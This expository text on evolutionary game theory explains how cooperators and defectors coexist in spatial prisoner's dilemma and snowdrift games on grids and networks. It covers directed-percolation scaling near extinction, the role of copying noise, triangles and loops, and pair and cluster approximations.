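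The mixed phase fluctuates more near a threshold. Far from one, a large grid contains many separate neighbourhoods whose ups and downs cancel out, but when cooperators are close to extinction, they form only a few colonies, and the total changes noticeably when one dies out or two merge. According to Hauert and Szabó, the distance over which players' strategies are correlated, the time the population needs to settle and the size of the fluctuations all grow without limit as the threshold approaches. To measure the last few cooperators, they enlarged their grid from 400 to 1,000 players on a side and averaged over up to a million time units. *Cooperation in noisy case*, a study of random regular graphs, reports that at low noise the variance grows roughly as the inverse square of the cooperators' share, so it roughly quadruples when the share halves.

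### Directed percolation

Directed percolation can be pictured as water seeping down through porous rock, in which each channel between neighbouring pores is open with a certain probability. If few channels are open, every trickle eventually stops, but above a critical probability some continue downwards for ever. The process is called "directed" because water never flows back up.

If depth stands for time, the same picture describes an epidemic. A wet pore is an infected person, who may infect neighbours before recovering. The disease may persist or die out, but because people catch it only from someone who is infected, it cannot return once it has died out.

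Near the upper threshold, cooperation behaves like an infectious disease. A cooperator can pass its strategy to a neighbour or lose it, and a defector can become a cooperator only by copying a cooperating neighbour. Near the lower threshold, defection spreads in the same way, and gangs of defectors correspond to outbreaks.

Two systems belong to the same universality class if they follow the same power laws close to a threshold, even if their detailed rules and the positions of their thresholds differ. Peter Grassberger and Hans-Karl Janssen conjectured that a model belongs to the directed percolation class if a single quantity falls to zero and there is a single absorbing state. In two dimensions, the share of the disappearing strategy should then shrink as the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.58. Halving the distance reduces the share by a third. At a hundredth of the distance,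 about 7 per cent of the share is left, whereas a straight-line decline would leave 1 per cent, so the curve drops steeply close to the threshold.

Four measurements on the square grid fit this value.

| Simulation | Strategy that dies out | Threshold | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Tőke, K = 0.1 | Cooperators | b = 1.8472 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
| Szabó and Tőke, K = 0.5 | Cooperators | b = 1.6644 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
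| Szabó and Tőke, K = 0.5 | Defectors | b = 1.2687 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| Hauert and Szabó, K = 0.1 | Cooperators | cost/net benefit = 0.02112 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |

At K = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke found no clear power law near the point where defectors die out. They explain that at low noise, the rates at which groups of defectors move, split and vanish change very unevenly with the temptation b, which hides the pattern. Without self-play, Szabó and Fáth find a power law with exponent 0.58 at both ends of the coexistence range.

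These games have two absorbing states, all-cooperation and all-defection, while the conjecture requires one. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, argue that the extinction of cooperators still meets this requirement. When the temptation is above 1, a few defectors added to an all-cooperator population tend to increase, so all-cooperation is unstable. A population near the extinction of cooperators therefore has only one stable absorbing state. They note that the conjecture also requires short-range interactions, no further symmetry between the strategies, no conserved quantity and no permanent differences between sites. Payoffs remove the symmetry, since swapping all cooperators and defectors changes who earns more.

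They also tested the prediction more stringently than by measuring the final share. On a triangular grid with up to 4,096 players on a side, where each player has six neighbours, they placed one cooperator among defectors and ran the Fermi rule at K = 1. They set R = 1, P = 0 and T = 1.1 and varied S until they found the threshold. Across 460 million such runs, the fraction in which any cooperators survived fell as time to the power −0.44, while the average number of cooperators over all runs rose as time to the power 0.22. Directed percolation predicts −0.45 and 0.23. With these predicted values, when the elapsed time increases tenfold, about 35 per cent of the surviving colonies of cooperators remain, and they are nearly five times as large on average. Their growth offsets the many losses, as expected in a population on the edge of extinction.

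### Extinction on a random graph

Hauert and Szabó compared a square grid with a random regular graph of the same degree and with a grid in which they had rewired 3 per cent of the links at random. As defection became more tempting, the share of cooperators fell linearly to zero on both the random regular graph and the rewired grid.

The difference comes from how many new players a colony reaches as it spreads. On the square grid, a player has 4 neighbours, 8 players two steps away and 12 players three steps away. On a large random regular graph of degree 4, these numbers are 4, 12 and 36, because the graph has very few short loops and so branches like a tree around any player. Ten steps away, there are 40 players on the grid and about 79,000 on the random graph. Descendants of one cooperator therefore meet each other more often on the grid than on the random graph, where they scatter.

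With scattered colonies, a simple equation for a small share ρ of cooperators is enough:

dρ/dt = gρ − hρ².

Here g is the average growth rate of a small isolated colony, and h > 0 measures how much colonies hinder one another when they meet. The share settles at ρ = g/h. Since g passes smoothly through zero at the threshold, the share near the threshold is proportional to the distance from it. On the grid, survivors cluster, so the average share ρ is a poor measure of how crowded they are, and the equation fails. Hauert and Szabó note that the power in directed percolation depends on the dimension of the space and is 1 in four or more dimensions and on trees.

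Cooperators also survived greater costs on the random regular graph than on the grid. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, call this surprising because compact clusters are harder to form on the random graph. Clusters protect cooperators, but members of a compact cluster mostly neighbor each other, so they have few defectors to convert.

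Cooperation can also change abruptly at a threshold. In *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025), players on a scale-free network imitate one another and pay a cost for each game they play. As this cost rises, the population switches suddenly from almost full cooperation to almost total defection. Villegas and Meloni find abrupt changes in theory when enough games involve three players. In a well-mixed population with T = 1.1 and their other payoffs, cooperation appears gradually as S rises if fewer than one game in eleven has three players, and jumps if more do. They also reproduced the jump with events that involve only two parties, provided that encounters leave a short-lived memory. Ordinary pairwise games without memory give the gradual change.

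### Does a network help coexistence in the snowdrift game?

The snowdrift game has a mixed state in a well-mixed population, so a network can only shift, widen or destroy it. Doebeli and Hauert reported in *Nature* in 2004 that spatial structure often works against cooperators in this game, though they later remarked that its milder conditions would, if anything, seem to favour them. In their 2004 model, players copied only neighbours who earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) describes the result for a grid with eight neighbours. Cooperators did somewhat better than in a well-mixed population when clearing the snow took little effort, and worse when it took a medium or large effort. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial on these simulations, adds that cooperators die out when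 the effort is large enough.

The payoffs of a lone cooperator explain why. Digging alone costs it c out of a benefit of 1, so it earns 8(1 − c) from eight defecting neighbours. In a well-mixed population, it does better than the defectors it compares itself with at every c below 1, because they have earned almost nothing. On the grid, it compares itself with a neighbour, which has earned 1 from it, so it does better only if 8(1 − c) is greater than 1, which means c below 7/8.

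Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) derived this limit in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations* and found that it agrees closely with simulations. At c = 7/8, a well-mixed population still has 22 per cent cooperators, while the grid has none. They used a rule under which players never copy a poorer neighbour, but report that the Fermi rule gave the same results.

Clusters do little to help cooperators in the snowdrift game, because a cooperator who joins one raises the payoffs of its fellow cooperators by less than it raises those of the defectors at the edge. An extra cooperating neighbour raises a cooperator's payoff by R − S = c/2, which is always less than one half, and a defector's payoff by 1. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the gains are 1 and b, which are nearly equal when b is close to 1.

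Fu and colleagues started the snowdrift game with 25 cooperators in the middle of a 200 × 200 grid of defectors. For c up to about 0.52, the cooperators spread as one connected cluster with specks of defectors inside. Between about 0.52 and 0.82, they broke into small branching clusters, and the average cooperator had more defecting than cooperating neighbours. Close to extinction, most clusters had one or two members. The size of the initial cluster made no difference, since a single cooperator could survive by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma on the same grid, cooperators close to extinction formed compact clusters instead. These needed about 60 members to survive when the cost was 14 per cent of the benefit, and cooperators died out at about 15 per cent.

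Roca and colleagues studied a much wider range of games, fixing R = 1 and P = 0 and varying T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They ran 100 simulations with 10,000 players for each of the 1,681 combinations. They also compared grids with random regular graphs of the same degree, which separates the effect of spatial arrangement from that of having few, fixed neighbours.

When players copied only richer neighbours, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, both the grid and the random graph lowered cooperation in the snowdrift game. Their effects were similar at degree 4, but the grid's was considerably larger at degrees 6 and 8. Roca and colleagues attribute this to triangles, which form when two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. The probability of this is 0 on the grid of degree 4, 0.40 at degree 6 and 0.43 at degree 8.

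They attribute the lower level of cooperation to the difference between a player's neighbourhood and the whole population. In the well-mixed snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors earn the same when a share ρ* of their neighbours cooperate. Copying creates clusters, so players near cooperators see a larger share of cooperators than the population average. If payoffs balance when this local share is ρ*, the overall share must be lower. This is compatible with the branching clusters of Fu and colleagues, because cooperators that are rare enough can have mostly defecting neighbours and still have more cooperating neighbours than chance would give them.

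The direction of the effect depends on the update rule. When players always copied the best-earning neighbour, grids with triangles raised cooperation in the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues use this to reconcile Hauert and Doebeli's result with an earlier study by Timothy Killingback and Doebeli, which used this deterministic rule and found that space helped cooperators.

They tested the Fermi rule at K = 0.1, 1 and 10 on the eight-neighbour grid. At K = 0.1 the outcome was close to that of the proportional rule, with less cooperation in the snowdrift game. The network mattered less at higher noise, and at K = 10 its effect on the snowdrift game was no longer weaker than its effect on the coordination games they also studied. They quote a calculation for very weak selection that predicts more cooperation than in a well-mixed population if S is greater than T − 1, and less if S is smaller.

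Their survey also found that, in the prisoner's dilemma, no rule except copying the best neighbour increased cooperation substantially, and they conclude that the famous benefit of spatial structure is not robust. For the four-neighbour grid, this conflicts less with the measured thresholds than it seems to, because coexistence does occur there but only in a very small part of the possible games. In Hauert and Szabó's simulations, cooperators disappeared at T = 1.021 and S = −0.021, less than half a step from the corner of the prisoner's dilemma region on Roca and colleagues' scale.

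The sliver meets the snowdrift game at S = 0, the weak prisoner's dilemma. In a well-mixed population, cooperators die out exactly at that border, whatever the temptation. On the four-neighbour grid, they can survive at S = 0 for temptations up to 1.078 if the noise is right, so the network widens coexistence there. At higher temptations, they need a positive S to survive, which makes the game a snowdrift game.

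Villegas and Meloni found that on the triangular grid, with T = 1.1 and K = 1, cooperators died out unless S was above 0.0375. At that threshold, a well-mixed population would have 27 per cent cooperators. A lone cooperator on the grid would need S above 0.18 to earn more than its neighbours, so clusters still help cooperators in this snowdrift game, but not enough to make up for living next to the defectors who exploit them.

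## Why can some noise help cooperators survive?

In a well-mixed population, the noise K affects only how fast cooperators disappear. On a network, it also affects the upper threshold b_c2, the highest temptation that cooperators can survive. On the square grid, cooperators need some noise to survive any temptation above 1, but too much noise also eliminates them.

### Thresholds at different noise levels

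Szabó and colleagues measured the threshold for many values of K on networks where every player has four neighbours. On the square grid, the threshold is 1 when K is close to zero, peaks near K = 0.32 and falls back towards 1 as K grows. Raising K at a fixed temptation therefore takes the population through two transitions. At b = 1.03, Szabó and Fáth find cooperators only between K = 0.084 and K = 1.151.

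The random regular graph behaves in the same way, with a peak near K = 0.37, according to *Cooperation in noisy case*. On the Kagome lattice, however, the threshold is 3/2 at K = 0 and only falls as K grows. This lattice consists of triangles joined at their corners, so each player belongs to two triangles and still has four neighbours.

| Network of degree 4 | Threshold as K goes to 0 | Noise at which the threshold is highest | Threshold as K grows without limit |
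|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 1 | about 0.32 | 1 |
| Random regular graph | 1 | about 0.37 | 1 |
| Kagome lattice | 3/2 | 0 | 1 |

These limits are extrapolations, because the time a population needs to settle grows without bound as K approaches zero. Szolnoki and colleagues therefore kept K at 0.002 or above on the Kagome lattice.

The low-noise limits are 1 and 3/2, with nothing in between, because changing b within that range never changes which of two neighbours earns more. When K is close to zero, players copy only neighbours who earn more. Suppose a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours faces a defector with n. The cooperator earns m and the defector earns nb, so the defector earns more if b is greater than m/n. Since m is at most 3 and n is at least 1, the only values of m/n above 1 are 3/2, 2 and 3. For any b between 1 and 3/2, the player with more cooperating neighbours therefore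 earns more, and the defector earns more if they have the same number.

### How a mistake extends a branch of cooperators

A defector earns more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours, and this advantage is enough to stop cooperators from spreading on a random regular graph. The graph has almost no short loops, so each defector beside a chain of cooperators has one cooperating neighbour and earns b. A cooperator inside the chain earns 2, and a defector that compares itself with this cooperator will copy it. The new cooperator has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, while its three defecting neighbours earn b each. At very low noise, none of them ever copies the new cooperator, which returns to defecting as soon as it compares itself with one of them. The chain also shrinks from its ends for the same reason.

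If one of the three defectors copies the newcomer by mistake, the newcomer earns 2 and is safe from its other two neighbours, and the branch has grown by one player. *Cooperation in noisy case* attributes the survival of cooperators on networks without triangles to such occasional mistakes.

The next table gives the probability that a defector copies a cooperator it looks at, when b = 1.05.

| Cooperator earns | Defector earns | K = 0.01 | K = 0.4 | K = 4 |
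|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 2.10 | below 0.001 | 0.438 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 3.15 | below 0.001 | 0.407 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 1.05 | above 0.999 | 0.915 | 0.559 |
| 3 | 2.10 | above 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.556 |

In the top three rows, both players have equally many cooperating neighbours and the defector has a slightly higher payoff. At K = 0.01, this small difference almost always decides the outcome. At K = 0.4, it hardly matters, but a cooperator with one more cooperating neighbour than the defector still wins about nine times in ten. At K = 4, even that extra neighbour makes little difference. Noise therefore helps cooperators when K is large compared with b − 1, the defector's advantage per cooperating neighbour, but small compared with 1, the value of an extra cooperating neighbour to a cooperator.

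*Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma* (Wu and Holme, 2009) gives a similar explanation. On the border between the two strategies, cooperators earn more than defectors on average, but the highest earners are defectors with three cooperating neighbours. Without noise, neighbours that compare payoffs with these defectors always copy them. Moderate noise makes this copying less likely, while cooperators still benefit from their higher average payoff.

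### Why too much noise removes the benefit of clustering

When K is very large, players copy each other almost regardless of payoffs. The limiting case, in which payoffs have no effect, is called the voter model. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, calculated what happens when payoffs have a weak effect. In their game, each player's payoff comes from a single pot shared with its neighbours. With four neighbours, cooperators win if contributions to the pot are multiplied by more than 5 and defectors win if the factor is lower, so the mixed phase disappears. At a factor of 5, each player's share of the return on its own contribution equals what it put in.

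The main step of their calculation also works for the weak prisoner's dilemma. Under blind copying, the number of links that join two cooperators settles at a steady level. A defector with n cooperating neighbours adds n such links when it switches, and its chance of switching is proportional to n. A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours removes m of them when it switches, and its chance of switching is proportional to the number of its defecting neighbours. Gains and losses balance only if, averaged over all links between a cooperator and a defector, the cooperator and the defector have the same number of cooperating neighbours.

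Cooperators still form clusters in this state, but those on the border have no more cooperating neighbours than the defectors they face. If both have n cooperating neighbours on average, the cooperators earn n and the defectors earn nb. Defectors are therefore favoured when b is above 1 and cooperators when it is below 1, which agrees with the simulated limit.

Takiguchi and Nemoto's calculation applies to an infinite network without loops. They note that on finite networks, and on infinite networks with one or two dimensions, which strategy wins depends more on the initial shares of cooperators and defectors than on the payoffs.

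### How triangles replace mistakes

On the Kagome lattice, cooperators can spread even when players make no mistakes. Suppose one triangle cooperates and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2. Each also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, who earn b each.

1. One of these defectors compares itself with the cooperator at the shared corner and copies it.
2. The corner cooperator now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The new cooperator earns 1.
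3. The last defector in the second triangle touches both of them and earns 2b.
4. If b is below 3/2, then 2b is less than 3. When this defector compares itself with the corner cooperator, it copies it, and the second triangle is complete.

The two new members earn 2 each, so neighbouring defectors who earn b cannot turn them back into defectors at low noise. The process can then repeat from their corners. If b is above 3/2, the last defector earns more than the corner cooperator. The corner cooperator may then copy the defector, which breaks up the original triangle.

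At very low noise, only about one attempt in four succeeds. The new cooperator has three defecting neighbours who earn more than it does, and it switches back if it compares itself with any of them. The attempt succeeds only if the last defector compares itself with one particular neighbour before that happens. A failed attempt does not harm the original triangle, so another can follow.

On networks of overlapping triangles, cooperation declines steadily as the noise K rises. *Cooperation in noisy case* attributes the decline to members of a triangle of cooperators copying defectors who earn less, which noise makes possible and which breaks up triangles that would otherwise last.

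Triangles help only if cooperation can spread from one to the next. Szabó and colleagues tested a grid of four-player groups, in which each player is linked to everyone in its own group and to one player in another group. This network has many triangles, but its threshold curve is almost the same as the square grid's. A group of four cooperators can convert a defector in the next group, but the convert then earns only 1, from its link to the cooperators, while each of the three defectors in its own group earns b from it. At low noise, the convert soon switches back.

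### How loops block growth

A loop is a path through the network that returns to its starting point without reusing a link. On the square grid, the shortest loops have four players. Because of these loops, when a defector on a straight front switches to cooperation, the defectors beside it gain a second cooperator to exploit. This doesn't happen on a network without loops, where no player outside a growing cluster of cooperators has two neighbors in it.

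Longer loops in the Kagome lattice have the same effect. Chains of cooperating triangles grow around a loop until a single defector separates them. That defector exploits cooperators in both chains and stops their growth.

*Cooperation in noisy case* compares the Kagome lattice with a network whose triangles also meet at single corners but are connected at random, so larger loops are rare. The random network has the higher threshold. A single tree of cooperating triangles could grow almost unobstructed on it, but from a random start, many trees grow at once and block one another, so cooperators and defectors still coexist.

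Loops also harm cooperators at high noise. When K is above about 0.4, the ordinary random regular graph, which has no triangles or other short loops, has the highest threshold of the degree-4 networks compared. Below that value, randomly connected triangles have the highest threshold.

### How general is the effect of triangles?

Based on simulations, Szabó and Fáth conjecture that cooperators can survive temptations above 1 at zero noise only on regular networks where overlapping triangles connect an infinitely large part of the system. Cooperators survived at low noise on the triangular lattice, the square grid with diagonal neighbours and a three-dimensional lattice with eight neighbours per player, which all meet this condition. They died out on the honeycomb and simple cubic lattices, which have no triangles.

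Connected triangles are not always enough, however. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2007) studied a ring where each node has two neighbours on each side in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks*. Overlapping triangles run all the way around this ring, yet its threshold falls to 1 as K goes to zero. They explain that this happens because advancing fronts on a ring cannot go around one another.

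On the ring at b = 1.03, rising noise takes the population from all-defection to coexistence, then to all-cooperation and finally back to all-defection. Adding a few random links removes the all-cooperation stage. The threshold still returns to 1 at zero noise if the added links amount to less than about 4 per cent of the original ones.

The peak at moderate noise can disappear even on a square grid if the game changes. In *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) found a peak when players met in pairs. When players met in groups of five, cooperators needed the smallest returns to survive as K approached zero. The researchers argue that sharing a group connects players who are not neighbours, much as extra triangles would. They found the same change on a random regular graph with groups of five.

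More triangles in a network do not guarantee more cooperation either. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (*The topological issues of cooperation*, 2011) compared several families of networks by their clustering coefficient, which measures how often a player's neighbours are also linked to each other. They call the relation between clustering and cooperation "far from trivial" and report that the outcome depends strongly on the initial mix of strategies.

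### The share of cooperators

The noise level that lets cooperators survive the greatest temptation may not be the one that produces the most cooperators in a given game. Wu and Holme measured the share of cooperators on grids of 40,000 players and a Kagome lattice of 30,000. On the square grid, this share was highest at about K = 0.3 for both temptations they tried, b = 1.02 and b = 1.045.

On the Kagome lattice and the grid with diagonal neighbours, the noise level K that most favours cooperators depends on the temptation b. For small b, the share of cooperators peaks at a moderate K. For somewhat larger b, a second peak appears at zero noise. When b is larger still, for example 1.2 on the Kagome lattice, only the peak at zero noise remains. So noise can increase cooperation on networks with overlapping triangles too, provided the temptation is small.

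At K = 0.01 on the Kagome lattice, the share of cooperators stays near one quarter until it drops to zero at about b = 1.5. The flat curve is expected, because changing b within this range never changes which of two compared payoffs is larger. Many of the cooperators formed isolated clusters of five, made of two triangles that share a corner. By counting the defectors needed to separate such clusters, Wu and Holme estimated a share of 0.25, and the simulations gave 0.256.

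### Copying a neighbour or imposing on one

Wu and Holme also tested a rule in which a player tried to impose its own strategy on a randomly chosen neighbour instead of copying that neighbour. The probability of success again followed the Fermi function. Cooperators did worse under this rule. At K = 0.3, their share was lower on all three lattices and they died out at a smaller temptation. On the square grid, they also survived over a narrower range of noise.

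This is surprising because the direction should not matter when every player has the same degree. Independent draws pick the two players on a link equally often in either order, and the payoff comparison is the same both ways. *Ordering in voter models on networks* (2010) and *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) make this point for blind copying.

The update schedule could create a difference between copying and imposing. Wu and Holme let each player act exactly once per round, in random order. Under copying, each player therefore revises once per round. Under imposing, several neighbours may target the same player in a round while no one targets another.

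Wu and Holme illustrate the effect with a defector that has two cooperating neighbours, one earning 3 and the other 1. At b = 1.02 and K = 0.3, their formulas give a probability of 0.248 that the defector becomes a cooperator in one round of copying and 0.246 in one round of imposing. They attribute the difference to spatial correlations, but under independent draws the two rules are identical for any arrangement of players. Their result therefore doesn't show that copying is better for cooperators than imposing in the standard model.

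### When players also copy the noise level

So far, every player has had the same K. Szolnoki and colleagues, who measured the square grid's thresholds, also gave each player its own K. When player x considers copying player y, it uses its own K to calculate the probability of copying. Two separate random draws with this probability then decide whether x copies y's strategy and whether it copies y's K.

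One simulation started with five values of K on a 1,000 × 1,000 square grid with b = 1.05. After about 1,000 time units, every player had the same K, while cooperators and defectors still coexisted. *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov, 2009) had already reported this kind of selection with up to 200 values.

To find the favoured K more precisely, Szolnoki and colleagues let two nearby values compete on small grids, typically 2,000 times for each pair. The favoured value was always slightly below the one that produces the most cooperators when everyone has the same K. A value of K spreads because players are more likely to copy it from neighbours who earn more, not because they aim for a high level of cooperation.

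Selection can favour some K values over others only while both strategies are present. In one run, every initial K was outside the range where cooperators can survive, and the last cooperator disappeared after 2,600 time units. After that, everyone earned nothing, so every copying probability was one half and K values spread or vanished by chance. When the researchers let players occasionally switch strategy at random, selection continued even at b = 1.1, which is above the highest temptation cooperators can otherwise survive. It favoured a K of about 0.25.

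On the Kagome lattice, selection favours the lowest available noise level K when the temptation b is above about 1.18. At smaller temptations, the result depends on the initial values of K. At b = 1.1, K evolves towards zero if all players start below 0.038, and towards 0.212 if they all start above 0.038 and within the range of coexistence. If the initial values cover the whole range of coexistence, K also evolves towards 0.212, which is close to the noise level with the most cooperators.

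## Can the mixed state be calculated instead of simulated?

The sum over links gives the exact expected change in the number of cooperators, but only for a known arrangement of players. An exact prediction would have to track the arrangement as it changes, and even a 10 × 10 grid has 2^100 possible arrangements, about 10^30. Researchers therefore track a few averages and make an assumption about everything else. The well-mixed equation uses only the share ρ of cooperators and assumes that a player's neighbours are a random sample of the population. The pair approximation also includes how often neighbours have the same strategy.

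### Building the pair approximation

Take a large regular graph where every player has z neighbours. Two numbers describe its state: the share ρ of cooperators, and the chance q_C that a neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. The chance q_D that a neighbour of a defector cooperates follows from these two. Counting the links between cooperators and defectors from either end gives the same number, so

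ρ(1 − q_C) = (1 − ρ)q_D.

If players sit at random, q_C and q_D both equal ρ. Clustering makes q_C larger than q_D.

The approximation assumes that the probability of a neighbour cooperating depends only on the player's own strategy. If a player cooperates, each of its neighbours cooperates with probability q_C, independently of the others and of players further away. For three players in a row, Szabó and Fáth calculate the probability of a given set of strategies by multiplying the probabilities of the two overlapping pairs and dividing by the probability of the middle player's strategy.

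Now take a link between a cooperator and a defector in the weak prisoner's dilemma. The cooperator has z − 1 other neighbours, and the chance that exactly m of them cooperate follows the binomial formula, as for m heads in z − 1 tosses of a biased coin:

[(z − 1)!/(m!(z − 1 − m)!)] × q_C^m × (1 − q_C)^(z − 1 − m).

Let n be the number of the defector's cooperating neighbours, including the cooperator on this link. Then n − 1 follows the same formula with q_D in place of q_C. The cooperator earns m and the defector earns nb, so if the defector compares itself with the cooperator, it copies it with probability

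W = 1/(1 + exp[(nb − m)/K]).

In the reverse comparison, the cooperator copies the defector with probability 1 − W.

The first rate equation averages the gains and losses over all values of m and n:

dρ/dt = ρ(1 − q_C) × average of [W − (1 − W)].

This is the sum over links again, with the binomial formula supplying the payoffs.

The second equation counts links between two cooperators. A defector with n cooperating neighbours adds n such links when it switches, and a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours removes m. A population of N players has Nz/2 links, of which a share ρq_C join two cooperators, so

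d(ρq_C)/dt = (2/z) × ρ(1 − q_C) × average of [nW − m(1 − W)].

### Finding the mixed state

In an unchanging mixed state, both averages are zero. The share ρ drops out of these conditions, leaving two equations for q_C and q_D. The link-counting rule then gives ρ = q_D/(1 − q_C + q_D). Szabó and Fáth describe two ways to solve such equations. One follows them through time from a chosen starting state. The other searches directly for an unchanging state, which is faster but also finds unstable states that a real population would leave.

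For z = 4, b = 1.05 and K = 0.4, the solution is q_C = 0.626 and q_D = 0.277, so about 43 per cent of players cooperate. The table shows the neighbourhoods of a linked cooperator and defector.

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator facing a defector | 5% | 26% | 44% | 25% | – |
| Defector facing a cooperator | – | 38% | 43% | 17% | 2% |

Over the whole population, cooperators earn 2.50 on average and defectors earn 1.16. But on the links where strategies change, the averages are nearly equal, at 1.88 for cooperators and 1.92 for defectors.

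The equations also give the range of b in which cooperators and defectors coexist. When cooperators are about to disappear, a defector next to one has no other cooperating neighbour, so n = 1 and the unknowns are q_C and b. At K = 0.4, rare cooperators can increase if b is below about 1.57. The same calculation for rare defectors shows that they can increase if b is above about 0.87, so both survive between these values.

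### How accurate is it?

In Szabó and Fáth's simulations of the square grid at K = 0.4, cooperators and defectors coexist between b = 0.952 and b = 1.073. The pair approximation correctly predicts that both strategies persist on either side of b = 1, where the well-mixed equation predicts a sudden change from all-cooperation to all-defection. But the pair approximation's range of coexistence is almost six times as wide as the range in the simulations.

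The calculated upper threshold also falls steadily as noise increases, from 2 at K near zero to 1.57 at K = 0.4 and 1.17 at K = 2, when it should peak at moderate noise. The false limit of 2 is reported by Szabó and Fáth, and also by Szabó and colleagues.

The limit follows from the equations for rare cooperators. A defector next to one cooperator earns b. If K is close to zero and b is between 1 and 2, a cooperator facing this defector earns more than it does with two or three cooperating neighbours, and less with one or none. If q_C starts above about 0.15, it settles at 0.60. A cooperator on the border then has at least two cooperating neighbours with probability 0.65, and the share of cooperators grows by about 12 per cent per unit of time. Above b = 2, a cooperator needs three cooperating neighbours to earn more than the defector, so clusters dissolve and cooperators die out.

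In a network without short loops, this growth does not happen at low noise, because a defector that has just copied a cooperator has no other cooperating neighbour and soon switches back. The pair approximation counts the new link between cooperators correctly but doesn't record which cooperators it joins. It gives every cooperator the same average chance of having cooperating neighbours, so it overestimates how many a new cooperator has.

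The pair approximation also depends on the network only through z, so it gives the same answer for the square grid, the random regular graph and the Kagome lattice. In simulations, however, their thresholds differ greatly at low noise.

### Following larger groups

The remedy is to track the probability of every arrangement of cooperators and defectors in a larger group of neighbouring players. For a 2 × 2 block on the square grid, symmetry reduces the 16 arrangements to five independent numbers. The payoffs of the players in the block also depend on the players around it, so the calculation builds larger patches from overlapping blocks. A 3 × 2 patch, for example, consists of two blocks that share a pair, and its probability is the product of the two block probabilities divided by the probability of the pair.

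The number of arrangements doubles with each added player, reaching 512 for a 3 × 3 block and 2,048 for a group of 11, so researchers write programs to generate the equations.

| Network of degree 4 | Group followed | Prediction compared with simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 2 × 2 | Threshold peaks at moderate noise and tends to 1 at both extremes, as simulated |
| Square grid | 3 × 3 | Same shape, and closer values |
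| Random regular graph | 5 or 8 | Wrong as K goes to 0, better at high noise |
| Random regular graph | 11 | Threshold falls to 1 as K goes to 0, as simulated |
| Grid of four-player groups | 4 | Threshold too high |
| Grid of four-player groups | 8 | Very close for K below 0.3 |
| Kagome lattice | 3 or 5 | Correct limit of 3/2 as K goes to 0 |
| Randomly connected triangles | 5 | Very close |

At K = 0.4, the 2 × 2 calculation still wrongly predicts that cooperators vanish abruptly as b increases. The 3 × 3 calculation predicts that they decline smoothly to zero at b = 1.066, close to the simulated 1.073.

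*Cooperation in noisy case* provides the results for the random regular graph. At low noise, this graph needs the largest group in the table, even though its near lack of short loops might suggest an easy calculation. Branches of cooperators grow on it only through a rare sequence of mistakes, so small groups miss part of the process. Five players are enough for the randomly connected triangles because a group that size contains two triangles that share a corner, and cooperation spreads from one triangle to the next. On the Kagome lattice, the same five-player calculation overestimates cooperation because it leaves out the longer loops that block growth.

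Calculations that follow a finite group of players do not give the exact behaviour close to extinction. In the pair approximation, the correlation between two players' strategies is multiplied by q_C − q_D with every step between them. This factor is about 0.35 in the example above, so the correlation is only 4 per cent at three steps. Near a threshold, simulated correlations extend beyond any group the calculation follows. On the square grid, the 3 × 3 calculation therefore gives a straight line instead of the 0.58 power law. Szabó and Fáth still recommend such calculations for estimating where coexistence is likely, because simulations near a threshold can take weeks.

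### What remains when noise is very high

When K is much larger than the payoff differences, the pair approximation simplifies to a formula. Ohtsuki and Nowak derived it in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (2006) for any number of strategies and several update rules. Their appendix covers the Fermi rule, which they call pairwise comparison.

The derivation relies on two processes that run at very different speeds. At high noise, players still switch strategies often, so the local arrangement changes quickly. But the two directions of copying are almost equally likely, so the share of cooperators, ρ, drifts only slowly, at a rate proportional to 1/K. The local arrangement therefore settles into the state it would reach if payoffs had no effect, before ρ changes much.

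Under blind copying, as in Takiguchi and Nemoto's calculation, links between cooperators stay constant in number only if the two players on a border link have equally many cooperating neighbours on average. That means 1 + (z − 1)q_D = (z − 1)q_C. Together with the link-counting rule, this gives

q_C = [(z − 2)ρ + 1]/(z − 1) and q_D = (z − 2)ρ/(z − 1).

With four neighbours and half the population cooperating, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 2/3 and a defector's neighbour with probability 1/3.

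These values make the neighbourhoods on a border link easy to describe. The cooperator faces the defector on the link and has, on average, one additional cooperating neighbour. Its remaining z − 2 neighbours are like random draws from the population. The defector faces the cooperator, has one additional defecting neighbour and also has z − 2 random neighbours. The difference in their average payoffs is therefore

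U_C − U_D = (z − 2)[ρR + (1 − ρ)S − ρT − (1 − ρ)P] + (R + S − T − P).

The first term is the usual well-mixed comparison, for z − 2 games. The second compares the cooperator's payoffs S and R with the defector's T and P in the two games that the network fixes. Dividing by z − 2 gives the same result as a well-mixed population playing a slightly different game. In that game, S rises by

H = (R + S − T − P)/(z − 2)

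and T falls by H, while R and P stay the same. Ohtsuki and Nowak call the result the replicator equation on graphs. It requires z above 2, and H shrinks towards zero as the number of neighbours grows, which brings back the ordinary replicator equation.

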